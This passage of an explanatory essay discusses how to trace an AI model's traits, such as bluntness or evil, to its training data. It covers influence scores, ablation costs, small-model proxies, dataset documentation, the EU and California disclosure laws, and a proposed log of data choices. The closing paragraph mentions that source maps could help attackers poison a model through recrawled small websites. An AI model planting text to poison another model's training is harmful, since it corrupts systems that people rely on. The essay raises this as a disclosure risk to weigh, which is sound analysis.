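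A more promising approach is to measure each document's influence on the trait itself. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the output in the influence formula with a persona vector, so that the score estimates how far a document moved the model toward a trait such as evil. They fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice, then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. The retrained models scored substantially lower on evil every time. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole set.

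The choice of target affected which texts scored highest. For a question about revenge, the ordinary formula favored text about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while the persona-vector version favored text about criminality and conspiracy theories. A shortcut that only measures how well each example lines up with the vector was 20 times faster and often worked about as well. But half of each dataset was bad by design, and any single trait is likely to be far rarer in a pretraining corpus.

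Even a perfect influence score would measure something slightly different from the effect of Larch's choice. Matlin and colleagues distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight and replacing one mixture with another, and an estimate for one doesn't apply to the others. Larch's choice was a replacement, and Larch has no copy of the forum to score.

### What an ablation can detect, and what it costs

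An ablation that compares models trained on the books with models trained on the forum answers the question directly. As an illustration, suppose that bluntness scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that Larch trains three models on each side. The standard error of the difference is

√(3² ÷ 3 + 3² ÷ 3) = √6 ≈ 2.4 points

A measured difference must therefore be almost 5 points to stand out from chance. If the true effect is exactly that large, the experiment will miss it about half the time. The true effect must be about 7 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

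Tice and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 processor hours for each 6.9-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the six runs would take 120,000 hours and cost around $210,000. Halving the detectable difference requires four times as many runs, or 480,000 hours. Tice and colleagues trained each model on only 550 billion tokens. Processor time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so six runs with models of the same size on Larch's full six trillion would take about 1.3 million hours.

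Larch could save money by training one model most of the way, then finishing one copy with the books and another with the forum, but this would test only late exposure. Raising the forum's share of the tokens from 1.7% to 10% would make any effect easier to see, but Larch would then have to guess how much of the effect remains at 1.7%. Larch should choose the trait before looking at the results, because if it tests twenty unrelated traits at the usual 5% threshold, it should expect one to pass by chance.

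### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

The usual way to save money is to run the experiment on small models. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* by training 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes and with three seeds. When they compared two corpora, the one that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. For some corpora, the standard deviation of billion-parameter models' scores across seeds was up to two percentage points on most tasks.

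*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared models trained on ten collections of text. A collection that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss on a test usually did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much compute. This held on some tests even when the small model's answers were no better than guesses. A model too weak to answer a questionnaire might therefore still show the effect of its training text in the probabilities it assigns. Models with fewer than 57 million parameters were unreliable predictors of the large model's results on two of the six tests.

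Training settings can also reverse a result. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a popular web corpus with a version that had fewer duplicates. The original did better at one learning rate (which sets how far the weights move at each step) and worse at a slightly higher one. Training the small models with a very low learning rate solved much of the problem. Their ranking of 23 corpora then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from larger, carefully tuned models.

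These studies measured loss and benchmark scores, so they don't show that effects on character carry over from small models to large ones. Those effects may not, because the first-person comments that Minder and colleagues added to pretraining helped much more in a larger model with more training. A null result in a small model would therefore be weak evidence about a large one.

Magnusson and colleagues trained models on the Dolma corpus with and without its Reddit posts, using three seeds at the largest size, and released them all. They scored these models on multiple-choice questions, mostly about knowledge and reasoning. Anyone could use the released models to test whether the Reddit posts made them blunter, at least as base models, without pretraining any new models.

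### What dataset documentation asks

To run an ablation, researchers must know what data to put in each arm, which requires a record of where the data came from. Francis and Kucera's manual for the Brown corpus named the two libraries that served as its sampling frame, which is why people can still discuss them. Machine learning had no comparable practice until 2018, when two groups proposed standard forms for documenting datasets.

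Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones that accompany electronic components. In it, the dataset's creators state why they made it, who paid for it, how they sampled it from any larger collection and what they removed. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for collections of language. In these, the compilers first give a "curation rationale", explaining which texts they chose and why, and then describe the speakers and the situations in which they spoke or wrote.

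Both forms include questions about the compilers' reasons, which makes them more useful than a list of sources for studying contingent choices. But each form describes a single dataset, while a developer combines many datasets and changes their weights. Neither form includes a question about what the compilers turned down.

Commercial developers disclose much less. The reports released with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 in 2025, called system cards, described the training data in broad categories such as public web pages, third-party material and text from users. In the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by researchers at Stanford, the average developer scored about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the subjects developers disclosed least about.

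### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish what the European Commission's notice calls a "sufficiently detailed public summary" of their training content. The official template covers the main public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. For crawled text, most developers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount collected. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the template requires less detail about licensed data, and developers may disclose more than it requires.

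The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the Commission will not audit the content itself, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. In early August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 39 published summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one.

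California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their datasets. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the summary must cover the sources, when the developer collected the data, whether it licensed or bought any, and whether it used synthetic data. Developers must also explain how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, which is the closest the law comes to requiring reasons. Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries.

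Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. On 5 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it, though the law firm Jones Walker stresses that this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July CAIDP wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected a decision later in the year.

### A log of acquisition choices

Under either law, Larch could disclose that it had trained on scanned books without revealing that they made up 1.7% of the training tokens, that the alternative had been a forum, or that it had chosen between them on price. Open projects such as Olmo 3 publish their training data, which allowed Ceron and colleagues to compare the political leanings of models with those of their corpora. But even a complete published corpus doesn't record deals that fell through. Most of what outsiders know about why Anthropic bought books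 came out in a lawsuit.

A short log, written when each decision is made, would fill the gap. The table shows what Larch's entry might contain, with invented details.

| Item | Larch's entry | Why a researcher needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 100 billion more tokens of good English | Sets the size of the replacement |
| Options | Forum licence at three times the budget, or scanned books | Identifies the text for each side of an ablation |
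| Reason | Price; nobody discussed the assistant's manner | Shows whether the choice was contingent |
| Fallback | Download a different collection of books | Reveals possible preemption |
| Overlap | 30% of sampled forum threads already in the web crawl | Shows how much text the refusal really kept out |
| Filtering | 130 billion tokens of books before, 100 billion after | Shows what reached the model |
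| Weight | One pass, 1.7% of pretraining; none in midtraining | Sets the share and timing to test |
| Sample | 10,000 forum threads, kept with the seller's permission | Allows a small test of the rejected source |

Researchers could not conclude from the log alone that the books made the assistant formal, but they could use it to choose an experiment that would test this. Matlin and colleagues suggest also recording the results of such experiments, including failures, so that others don't have to repeat them. However, people may write down the reason that looks best, so emails from the time would be a useful check, as they were in Anthropic's case.

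### Developers' objections

The main objection is that training data is a trade secret. xAI's lawsuit described datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also claimed that the law would take its property, but the judge found this claim too abstract, PPC Land reports. In a brief supporting the law, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what people can learn about systems that shape their access to information.

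Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing the full log than to AB 2013. Larch may have spent a lot on experiments to find its mixture weights, and the next seller would like to know what price Larch refused. Publishing the log after a few years would reduce the harm, because data mixtures lose value as new models replace old ones. Larch could also show the log to outside researchers under a confidentiality agreement, which is enough for an ablation.

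Legal risk may be a bigger deterrent. An entry stating that staff had downloaded pirated books to save time would be strong evidence for writers suing over those books, and Anthropic's settlement shows how costly such a claim can be. A court can demand internal records, so keeping them unpublished offers limited protection, and staff have a reason never to write the entry. Lawmakers could bar the use of such logs in court, but that would deprive some writers of evidence for a fair claim.

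Developers can also object that a detailed list of sources would help attackers poison a model by planting text for it to learn from. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that maps of influential sources could guide such attacks. The risk is greatest for small websites that a crawler will visit again, and low for printed books that Larch has already scanned and for a forum it never licensed. A developer could withhold the names of vulnerable sites and still publish how much text of each kind it used, what it turned down and why.
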